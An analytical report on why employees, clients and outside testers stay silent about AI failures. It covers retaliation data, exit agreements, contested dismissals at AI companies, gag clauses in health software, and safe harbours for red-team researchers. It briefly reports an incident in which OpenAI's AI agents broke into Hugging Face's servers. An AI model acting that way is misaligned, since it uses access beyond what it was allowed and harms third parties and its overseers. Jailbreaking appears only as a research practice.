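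Resignation therefore seems at least as common as fear. But a different kind of evidence links silence more closely to fear. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a meta-analysis, compares two beliefs. *Perceived impact* is the belief that speaking up can change something, which is close to p. *Psychological safety* is the belief that speaking up carries little personal risk, so it is low when people think r is high.

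Psych Safety's summary of *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* gives the share of the predicted differences between people that each belief accounted for, based on 162 papers:

| Belief | How much people speak up | How much people withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking up can change something | 67% | 11% |
| Speaking up is safe | 28% | 85% |

These percentages suggest that people who feel unsafe withhold more and that people who expect results say more. They are shares of only the differences that the analysis could predict, so they don't mean that fear causes 85% of silence.

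Voice and silence can have different causes, even though a person who sees a single problem either reports it or doesn't. Surveys cover behaviour over months and many problems, so one person can score higher than another on both. A tester who finds 20 faults might report ten and conceal ten, while a tester who finds two might report one and conceal one. The first tester then scores higher on both measures. Across the studies that Sherf and colleagues combined, the correlation between voice and silence was only −0.15, where −1 would mean that they were perfect opposites.

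Sherf and colleagues explain the different causes by people's goals. People speak up to achieve something, so speaking up depends on hope of a result. They stay silent to avoid harm, so silence depends on how threatening the situation seems. Sherf and colleagues tested this in a second study that followed employees for six months. Earlier beliefs about impact and safety predicted later behaviour, but earlier behaviour did not predict later beliefs, as one would expect if the beliefs affect the behaviour.

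*Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a newer meta-analysis of 84 studies and 34,975 people, found that burnout was higher among those who spoke up less and withheld more. It did not compare fear with futility as reasons for silence, but its result suggests a weakness in studies that do. An exhausted employee may rate the workplace as unsafe and also remember withholding a lot, which would link the two answers even if fear had not caused the silence. Those studies also asked about workplace problems in general, and problems with AI systems could differ.

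The surveys of reasons and the meta-analysis can both be right. Suppose everyone in an office believes that management ignores complaints, but only some of them fear punishment. The shared belief could keep all of them quiet, but it would not explain why some withhold more than others. A statistical comparison of those employees would link the difference to fear.

Under the decision rule, improving one expectation does little if the other remains bad enough. When the chance of a remedy was 20%, the annotator with no other job to go to would report only if a fix was worth more than 25. If that chance is only 2%, the fix must be worth more than 250. Removing all risk of being fired would lower that to 50, which is still twice the original threshold. A deployer that protects people who report but never acts on their reports should expect to hear about only the worst problems.

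### How often employers retaliate

Whether people are right to fear retaliation depends on how often employers punish those who report. The best sources are surveys that ask a broad sample of employees whether they saw wrongdoing, whether they reported it and what happened next. Janet Near and Marcia Miceli analysed a government agency's surveys of this kind among US federal employees. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and whose identity was known, about a fifth said in the early 1980s that they had suffered retaliation, rising to about a third by 1992.

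Most people in these surveys who reported wrongdoing therefore did not say they had been punished. But employees had to judge what counted as retaliation. Some may have blamed their report for a bad appraisal they would have received anyway, and others may not have noticed that a manager had passed them over. Federal employees also have more job security than most annotators or contractors.

Near and Miceli found that retaliation was more likely when the wrongdoing was serious and when the employee reported it outside the organisation. A more serious problem makes a remedy more valuable, but it may also give the employer a stronger reason to punish whoever reveals it. If the risk of retaliation rises faster than the value of a remedy, frightened people could report moderate problems and hide the worst ones.

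Even a perfect survey of people who reported problems would miss the risk facing those who kept quiet. Suppose 100 employees work for a tolerant manager who punishes 5% of reports, and 80 of them report a problem. Another 100 work for a vindictive manager who punishes 60%, and only 10 of them dare to report. The first manager punishes four people and the second punishes six, so 11% of the 90 who reported suffer retaliation. If all 200 had reported, the rate would have been 32.5%, because 90 of the 110 who stayed silent worked for the vindictive manager.

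Studies of known whistleblowers have the opposite problem. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases chosen at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers. The cases span 15 industries and date from 1978 to 2020. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to reconstruct what each person had feared and what had happened to them. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range whose lower figure counts only the definite cases.

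| Finding | Definite cases out of 30 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Suffered retaliation | 17 | 57% to 67% |
| Career suffered | 13 | 43% to 57% |
| Fear of retaliation was a deterrent | 13 | 43% to 83% |
| Doubt that anyone would act was a deterrent | 12 | 40% to 83% |
| Social pressure was a deterrent | 14 | 47% to 77% |
| Sought anonymity | 4 | 13% |

Harassment was the most common form of retaliation, in 27% to 37% of cases, followed by unjust dismissal, in 20% to 30%. At least four people received death threats. However, whistleblowing helped the careers of 17% to 30% of the whistleblowers.

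Where Beri and Baker had enough information to judge, fear of retaliation was present in 13 of 18 cases and doubt that anyone would act in 12 of 17, about seven in ten for both. Because all of these people reported anyway, the cases show what whistleblowers had to overcome but can't show whether fear or doubt stops more of the people who never report.

The retaliation figure is also a much weaker guide to the risk of reporting than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and their employers punish 100 of them. Punished people are more likely to become well known, because they may sue or go to the press and their stories interest journalists more. If 15% of the punished and 1% of the others end up on a public list, the list will contain 15 punished people and nine others. Retaliation would then appear in 63% of the listed cases, within the range Beri and Baker found, even though the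 true rate was 10%.

Nobody knows the real rates of publicity, so nobody can use them to correct the figure. The same bias affects any tally of named disputes at AI companies, because it can include only disputes that became public.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample favours famous cases. They suspect that this is one reason so few people in it sought anonymity, since a whistleblower who stays anonymous is less likely to become famous. They also suggest that stress led some people to make poor decisions. All four who sought anonymity obtained it, though two later lost it.

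The whistleblowers were also less vulnerable than many people who depend on an AI deployer. At least 90% were insiders, and about 80% of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least half had a postgraduate degree. An annotator on a short contract might face similar retaliation with less money, less legal help and a smaller chance of finding other work.

### When each person expects someone else to report

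People may also keep quiet because they know that others have seen the same problem. Psychologists call this the *bystander effect*. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join a discussion over an intercom in which one participant seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought that they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought that four others could hear it too.

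Darley and Latané called the cause *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could act instead. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain et al., 2019) found a similar effect among employees, who were less likely to raise an issue with a manager if they believed their colleagues also knew about it.

The bystander effect reduces the number of reports more than the number of problems reported by at least one person. If five witnesses each have a 31% chance of reporting and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is 84%, almost the same as when there is only one witness. But people who depend on the same deployer share the same reasons to keep quiet. If fear cut each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 41%. It would fall further if they tended to copy one another, because their decisions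 would no longer be independent.

Widespread silence does not by itself prove a bystander effect. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 26 of the 34 people who had kept quiet said that their colleagues were also uncomfortable raising the issue. They weren't relying on those colleagues to report it. An employee of an electronics firm said that all his colleagues were frustrated by a system that didn't work properly, but that "nobody in Texas is responding". Complaining was futile because the people who could have fixed the system apparently took no notice.

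The bystander effect could be strongest among ordinary users of AI, although none of these studies tested that. Someone who gets a dangerous answer from a popular chatbot may assume that thousands of others have seen it and that one of them has reported it. That assumption is often reasonable for a faulty car part, but a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and chance, so that person may be the only one who has seen the answer.

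## Confidentiality, pay and dismissal inside AI companies

Sought-after researchers can often move to another AI company within weeks, but a new employer can't replace everything they would lose by leaving.

### What an employee would give up

Equity is often the largest loss. AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or similar units, which *vest*, or become the employee's to keep, over several years. Employees who leave early lose whatever has not vested. Vested shares in a private company are also hard to sell, because the company usually decides who may sell and when. Employees of a listed company such as Microsoft can instead sell theirs on the stock market.

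Some employees' right to stay in the country also depends on their job. In the United States, workers on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled staff, generally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change their immigration status or leave. A sought-after researcher may find a new sponsor in that time, but a dispute over why they were dismissed could slow the search.

A bad reputation is harder to escape in a small field. If a company accuses someone of leaking, every rival with secrets of its own has a reason not to hire that person.

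Safety researchers would lose influence too. Many took the job to make AI less dangerous, and leaving would end their access to unreleased models and their say in how the company tests them. They might therefore not report a modest fault, so that they are still employed and trusted when a dangerous one appears. In the decision rule, influence adds to W even though it isn't part of their pay. Staying silent for this reason can feel responsible, and sometimes it is, but they could use the same argument next time to excuse silence about a slightly worse fault.

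But caring about the work also encourages complaints, because it raises B, the value of a remedy. People who joined to prevent harm may complain more than colleagues who joined for the pay.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

People normally stop depending on a company when they leave it, which is one reason so many harassment charges come from people who have already lost their jobs. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Those who refused could lose vested equity, so employees could still depend on OpenAI after they left.

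Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign. He risked about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports and campaigns to protect people who report problems at AI companies. AIWI also reports, citing a post on the forum LessWrong, that the agreements bound more than 500 former employees. Many of them may have had nothing critical to say, so the figure doesn't show how many critics were silenced.

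Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by the terms and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days OpenAI promised not to do so and released most former employees from the ban on criticism. The terms could still have discouraged criticism even if OpenAI never enforced them, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that everyone obeys.

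In June 2024, 13 people published the open letter "A Right to Warn". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on risk-related criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

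All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, while five of the seven former employees gave their names. This is what we would expect if depending on an employer makes people less willing to criticize it openly, but the numbers are tiny and one current Google DeepMind employee signed by name.

Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details. The agreements the signatories objected to may have been the reason, because confidentiality terms restrict facts more than opinions. An employee can call a company reckless without revealing anything confidential, but can't describe a failed safety test without doing so. The public may therefore hear many warnings from AI staff but few facts that anyone can check.

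Published research could supply some of those facts, but Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish work on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks). OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

### Do confidentiality terms really keep people quiet?

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) used changes in the law to study what these agreements do. Simply comparing staff who sign strict agreements with those who don't couldn't show this, because the two groups and their employers may differ in other ways.

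After the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois restricted employers' use of non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct such as harassment. Three economists compared how reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers anonymously, changed in those states and elsewhere. After the laws took effect, workers in the three states gave their employers lower ratings and wrote more about harassment.

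Workplaces are unlikely to have become worse just as the laws took effect, so the most likely explanation is that the agreements had kept people from sharing bad news, even on a website that doesn't publish reviewers' names. The main weakness of this explanation is that people in the states that passed such laws may also have been becoming more willing to talk about harassment.

The study is good evidence that confidentiality terms can suppress reports at AI companies, but weak evidence of how many they suppress. A detailed account of a dangerous model is much riskier for its author than an anonymous review, because it could point to the few people who had tested the model. The laws also covered only unlawful conduct, and many AI failures break no law.

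### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

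Neither side disputes those facts. They disagree about why the three lost their jobs.

OpenAI first said that three employees it had fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A week later, the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were.

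The three published a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a news site, and denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. Each also gave an account of what the company had told them:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
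- **Wang** said that the reason given was access to an executive's email. OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

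Koch (2026) gives more of Wang's side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two others. According to the piece, Wang opened the executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch helps run AIWI, and the piece is openly critical of OpenAI.

During its investigation, OpenAI's security team asked the three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Some of the chats reportedly used disappearing messages, a setting that would help someone hide a leak but that many people use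 for ordinary privacy.

Both accounts could be partly right. An employee can break an information rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who annoy it. OpenAI's account would look much weaker if employees who handled information in similar ways but had raised no concerns kept their jobs. Only OpenAI has the records needed to check this.

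OpenAI's account gets some support from the public posts of the three, who had all written about the dangers of AI in the weeks before. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so. The company had apparently tolerated open criticism, which again suggests that employees may be freer to share opinions than information. AI companies also have secrets that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal, so strict rules need not be a pretext.

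The dismissals could frighten other employees whichever account is true. The researchers wrote in their letter that abrupt terminations were "chilling the open culture" at OpenAI and that communications about them had left current employees "afraid to speak". Wang warned colleagues who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next". These claims and warnings come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a measurement of how their former colleagues reacted.

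Talking to METR was part of Korbak's work, however, so colleagues who can't tell which conversations got him fired may avoid all such conversations, including those the company wants them to have. A published list of the rules he broke would reassure anyone who had not broken them. OpenAI may have had privacy or legal reasons for not publishing one, but without it staff have to guess which rules he broke.

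The law would have removed little of that uncertainty. In Nolan (2026), *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the policy lawyer Charlie Bullock says that California protects employees who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private outside groups or the press.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that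 the models could ship on time.

If that report is right, those two employees did speak up, and their colleagues could learn from it that speaking up did not work. In the decision rule, the warnings lowered p and the dismissals raised r.

### Other contested dismissals

OpenAI and former employees have disagreed over dismissals before. In April 2024 the company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a harmless brainstorming paper, according to Free Press Journal. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans to allow pornographic content on ChatGPT (CNN, 2026). The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation the executive called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different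 employees this week*.

Some dismissals of staff who have criticised safety decisions would occur by chance, although a series of them looks like a pattern of retaliation. Suppose 30% of a company's staff have criticised a safety decision, and the company dismisses 50 people a year for unrelated reasons. About 15 of those 50 will be critics. Some of the 15 will believe they were dismissed for their criticism, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them from people the company did punish.

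In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued xAI and its parent company SpaceX in a California court for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim says that he repeatedly complained about weak safeguards on the chatbot Grok, and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, abruptly fired him in September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders (*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns*, Claims Journal, 2026, reprinted from Reuters). xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment, and the allegations remain unproven.

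Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that the supervisor ignored those instructions. If so, Musk's commitment to safety did not protect Kim from his direct manager. Kim filed the suit about nine months after losing his job, and days after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, named him its president. By then xAI no longer controlled his income, and he had found another job in the field.

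### Misuse by a customer: the dispute at Microsoft

The disputes at OpenAI and xAI concern how companies build and test models, while Microsoft employees objected to how a customer was using the company's technology.

In April 2025 two employees interrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event to protest against the Israeli military's use of the company's cloud and AI services. Microsoft dismissed one of them and cut short the notice period of the other, who had already resigned. In May Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence to date that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

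In August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. That month Microsoft dismissed four employees after protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company said they had seriously broken its rules. In September Microsoft announced that a new review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, and it cut off some storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

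Microsoft dismissed these employees for disruptive protests, which many employers would punish whatever the cause, and not for filing a report. Other staff could still conclude that objecting to this customer was dangerous, since they may not trust the distinction between protesting and reporting, and people outside the company rarely make it.

The order of events also affects p. Months of protest came before a review that found nothing, while the press investigation led to action within seven weeks. The protests may have helped draw journalists' attention, but an employee with evidence of misuse would have reason to take it to a newspaper, even though that is riskier.

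Part of the explanation is that Microsoft had incomplete information. Smith told staff that the company had not looked at the stored content, out of respect for its customer's privacy, and that the journalists had sources with information Microsoft lacked. Employees of a cloud company may therefore suspect misuse but be unable to prove it, which makes a report less likely to succeed even if managers treat them well.

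In November 2025 Microsoft opened Trusted Technology Review, an internal channel through which employees can raise concerns about how the company develops and supplies its technology. Employees can report anonymously, which lowers the risk, but the channel will make them more likely to expect a report to have an effect only if they hear that some reports changed a decision.

### What company policies promise

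In October 2024, five months after the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. By January 2026 it had expanded the policy from three pages to 13, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges the new version the most comprehensive in the industry. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations and considers eight at least partly met, although OpenAI said its revision was already under way.

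OpenAI's new policy treats AI safety as a separate category of concern, with its own reviewers. The company promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and send an update within 30 days. After closing a case of retaliation, discrimination or harassment, it will check on the person who reported it again 30 to 45 days later. These deadlines address the belief that reporting is futile as much as the fear of retaliation, because people who hear nothing back tend to assume that nothing happened.

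AIWI also found gaps in the policy. It doesn't establish that employees could enforce its promises in court, explain how independent the investigators are from the legal department and executives, or offer a way to appeal. It contains no commitment to publish how many reports come in and what happens to them. Employees therefore have no figures from which to estimate r or p, and still have to rely on stories about colleagues.

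OpenAI has promised not to retaliate, and it maintains that the October dismissals were not retaliation. How well such a promise protects employees also depends on the process for deciding whether a dismissal was retaliation, and the company initially makes that decision itself.

In January 2026 Anthropic had a public policy for reporting breaches of its main safety framework, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of what seven companies disclose, found that reporting channels varied widely in scope, protection against retaliation and the independence of the people who review reports. Unpublished policies may be good, but applicants can't compare them before taking a job.

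AIWI argues for getting legal advice before any internal report, citing research by Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. That figure could reflect how many whistleblowers report internally rather than a higher risk of retaliation when they do. If 95 of every 100 whistleblowers report internally and employers punish a tenth of reports by either route, 95% of retaliation cases will come from internal reports. Near and Miceli's surveys, which compared the two routes, found retaliation more likely after external reports.

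### What a few public cases can and can't reveal

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing related to AI safety and published 22 of them. Six involve named whistleblowers, including Kokotajlo; Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over research on the risks of AI; and Frances Haugen, who released internal documents from Facebook. In the other 16, from March 2025 to February 2026, insiders spoke anonymously to journalists.

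All six named people tried internal channels first. Three later founded AI accountability organisations, and one still works for the company concerned. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000, but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story.

In one of the anonymous cases, more than 30 current and former annotators for xAI reported that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. They spoke up even though annotators are among the most dependent people in the industry. Their number and anonymity probably both helped, since xAI would have found it hard to single out one source among 30.

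Anonymity is becoming harder to rely on. In another of AIWI's cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly connected a version of ChatGPT to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to compare news stories with internal records and identify who had access to the leaked information. Staff who believe such a tool works will expect a higher chance of retaliation even when they leave out their names.

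AIWI infers from its collection that anonymous reports now far outnumber public ones. That may be true, but the collection can't establish it, because the named cases go back most of a decade, the anonymous ones cover a year, and AIWI chose both sets from a longer list. It relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side. One entry is about delays to data-centre deals rather than a failure or misuse. AIWI found that some change at the company followed in all six named cases, but cases in which nothing changed are less likely to become well known.

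Even so, a few public cases of retaliation can silence many people. Suppose employees put the chance of retaliation at 2%, value what they would lose at 100 units and the effort of reporting at 1, and think a report has a 20% chance of getting a problem fixed. They will report any problem if they value fixing it at more than 15 units. Then the company dismisses three colleagues, and everyone's estimate of the risk rises to 5%, though the true risk may not have changed. The threshold doubles to 30. In a company of 3,000 people, the three dismissals have stopped everyone from reporting problems valued between 15 and 30 units.

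The number of public retaliation cases doesn't indicate how many employees stay silent. Suppose 200 people raise concerns at one company and 2% of them suffer retaliation, while at another only eight dare to speak up and half of them do. Each company produces four cases. If the remaining critics at the second company then give up, it will produce no new cases and will look from outside like the better place to work.

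Asking employees directly would be more informative. AIWI has designed an anonymous survey of staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, about their concerns and what stops them from raising them. In June 2026 it was still inviting responses and had not published its report. Respondents will be volunteers, and a survey run by a whistleblower campaign may attract people with a grievance and miss the most frightened, so the results will be better evidence of why people keep quiet than of how many do.

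## Users, clients and testers who could lose access

An AI company can end clients' contracts, close users' accounts or stop inviting outside testers to test its models. How much losing access matters to them depends on what they use it for. A client may have built a product on the company's model and a tester may need access for their next study, while many consumers could do without it.

### What hospitals could not tell one another

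Hospital software is a well-documented precedent for suppliers keeping their clients quiet. In 2009 Ross Koppel, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Kreda, a software designer, wrote in a medical journal that most contracts for health software barred hospitals from openly disclosing problems it caused, even to other hospitals using the same product. According to Penn Medicine's summary of the article, some software confused pounds with kilograms when calculating doses from patients' weight, and some wrongly removed warnings about fatal drug allergies.

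If a program reads a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, the dose more than doubles. Suppose this happens in one of every 10,000 orders. A hospital with 5,000 such orders a year would see it about once every two years, and could easily blame a typing mistake. Two hundred hospitals that size would together see it about 100 times a year, and would suspect the software if they compared notes. A ban on comparing notes can therefore prevent hospitals from recognising a fault, as well as from publicising one they already know about.

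The vendors also avoided liability by relying on a legal doctrine that treats doctors and nurses as "learned intermediaries", experts who can be expected to notice and correct a program's mistakes. In one case, a trauma team caught a program miscalculating the pressure inside patients' skulls. If the team had missed the error, the hospital would have been responsible for any harm. According to CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011), the American Medical Informatics Association called it unethical for contracts to free vendors from responsibility for such defects.

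In 2015 the news organisation POLITICO obtained 11 contracts from hospitals that used six of the largest vendors of electronic health records. Ten of the contracts blocked the hospital from telling the public about safety problems, Healthcare Dive reported. The vendors said they were only protecting their intellectual property. Eleven contracts are a small sample, and their wording can't show how many reports they stopped. Some hospitals would have kept quiet anyway to avoid alarming patients or inviting lawsuits.

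### The American rule against gag clauses

In 2015 officials at ONC, the US government office that oversees health software, opposed these clauses but said they had no power to police them. Congress later passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which ONC used to write a rule that has applied to new contracts since June 2020. The rule's current text, eCFR's *§ 170.403 Communications*, bars developers of certified health software from restricting what people say about six subjects, including the software's usability, its security and users' experiences with it.

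The protection is strongest for reports to official bodies. When a nurse tells a government agency, an accreditation organisation or a patient-safety organisation about a hazard, the developer can't restrict the report, even if it contains confidential information. A doctor who writes a blog post has less protection. The developer can still forbid the doctor from revealing parts of the software that users never see, and limit screenshots to the number needed to explain the problem.

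Developers may no longer sign or enforce contracts that break the rule. ONC's *The Communications Condition of Certification* (2022) explains that if an old contract still contains a gag clause, the developer must tell the customer in writing every year that it won't enforce the clause. The letters matter because people may obey a clause they believe is enforceable, as former OpenAI employees may have done with their exit agreements.

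But the rule binds developers, so a hospital that buys its software can still discipline a nurse for talking about it. Only a hospital that develops its own certified software must let the employees who use it speak. The rule also doesn't cover an AI tool from a company with no certified products. And a hospital that must soon renew its contract may still worry that embarrassing the vendor will lead to a higher price or worse service.

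The government may also shrink the certification programme. In December 2025 it proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and dropping a requirement for "model cards", which describe AI tools. The official summary, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists changes to several other duties of developers but none to the rule on communications, which was still in force in August 2026. However, if some products left the programme, their users would lose the rule's protection.

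Nobody appears to have measured whether hospitals reported more faults after the rule took effect. Researchers could compare reports about certified and uncertified software before and after 2020, since only reports about certified software gained protection.

### What AI clients risk

AI companies' standard terms resemble one part of the old hospital contracts. Anthropic's terms disclaim any promise that its products are accurate, reliable or secure, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A business that builds on a model under such terms may have to answer to its own customers for errors it can't fix.

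It is harder to find out whether AI contracts also stop clients from talking about faults, because large clients negotiate in private and nobody seems to have published a collection of their contracts like POLITICO's. A contract could have this effect without mentioning faults. David Classen, who co-wrote a 2011 Institute of Medicine report on health software, told POLITICO that insiders saw confidentiality and intellectual-property clauses as the biggest barriers to reporting harm. Many commercial contracts contain such clauses, and a cautious lawyer could read them as covering a log of a model's errors.

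Even a client that is free to speak has its own reputation to protect. Suppose a company sells accounting software and finds that the AI model inside it sometimes invents figures. The company thinks a public warning has a 20% chance of getting the model fixed and a 10% chance of ending its contract for the model. If the contract ended, the company would lose 200 units, partly because it would have to rebuild its product around another model. The warning would also lose it 15 units in sales and take 1 unit of effort.

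The company's expected loss from speaking publicly is 0.1 × 200 + 15 + 1 = 36, so under the decision rule it speaks only if a fix is worth more than 180. If a law against gag clauses cut the chance of losing the contract to 2%, the threshold would fall to 100, or to 25 if the company also had no sales to lose. A legal right to speak therefore helps clients least when the model's failures make their own products look bad.

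If the client complains only to the AI company, the company may fix the fault for that client, but other businesses that use the same model won't know to check the figures they have already produced.

### Testers without an invitation

Many outside testers have no contract to negotiate, only an account that the company can close. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and drew on their own experience as researchers. They found that leading companies' terms banned much of what testers do, such as *jailbreaking* (getting a model to ignore its safety restrictions). The bans were meant to stop malicious users, but they also let a company close a researcher's account without giving a reason.

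Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. It gave no refunds, so the artist's costs quickly reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it harder to open a new account.

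According to Longpre and colleagues, some researchers responded to the risk of suspension by delaying or narrowing their work until they had seen what happened to others. Some shared findings only with close contacts. Researchers also had an incentive to study milder problems, such as harmful text instead of more provocative images. When dependence prevents people from finding a fault, even a perfect reporting channel would not receive a report of it.

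Testers can avoid some of this risk by choosing models they can run themselves. Much of the research that Longpre and colleagues knew of was on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and test without an account that Meta could close. If that pattern is general, the public will know more about the faults of downloadable models than about those of models kept on companies' servers. But OpenAI's models were also popular with testers because they performed well and had many users, so fear of losing access was clearly not the only thing that decided what people tested.

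The evidence comes from informal discussions among people who had chosen to do safety research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the risks had deterred entirely. They also say OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their account is good evidence that companies suspended some researchers and that others worried about being suspended, but it can't show how many tests or reports that worry prevented.

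Unclear rules can make a small risk look larger. Of the seven companies, only Google and Inflection gave users any reason for enforcement decisions, and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. A researcher who hears about a suspension but not the reason for it can't tell whether similar work is safe.

### Safe harbours for researchers

Researchers also face some risk of being sued. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission, and another law restricts bypassing technical protections on copyrighted work. In 2022 the Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop companies from suing. OpenAI has argued in court that The New York Times hacked ChatGPT while preparing its copyright lawsuit. The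 newspaper was already suing OpenAI when the company made this argument, but a researcher could still worry about facing the same one.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises for AI companies to make:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The company would not sue or threaten people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for disclosing flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company would try not to suspend or restrict their accounts, and would reinstate any it had penalised by mistake.

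Researchers need both promises, because a company that never sues can still close an account. The main objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and answer for their conduct, or that an independent appeal could restore an account afterwards. Legal protection would depend on what the researcher had done, so someone who stole data could not claim it. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that vetting could let a company choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

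The proposal had some effect. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Anthropic later began paying for certain jailbreaks that could help people build weapons or attack computers. But *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Payments make reporting more worthwhile only for the flaws a company has chosen to pay for. Someone who studies whether a chatbot treats women unfairly gets no money from a scheme for weapons-related jailbreaks.

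In 2026 HackerOne, which runs schemes that pay people to find security flaws, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. HackerOne says organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to take no legal action over it, and to support researchers whom others sue over authorised work. CyberScoop's report on the safe harbour names no AI developer that has adopted it, and the promises it describes cover lawsuits but not account closures.

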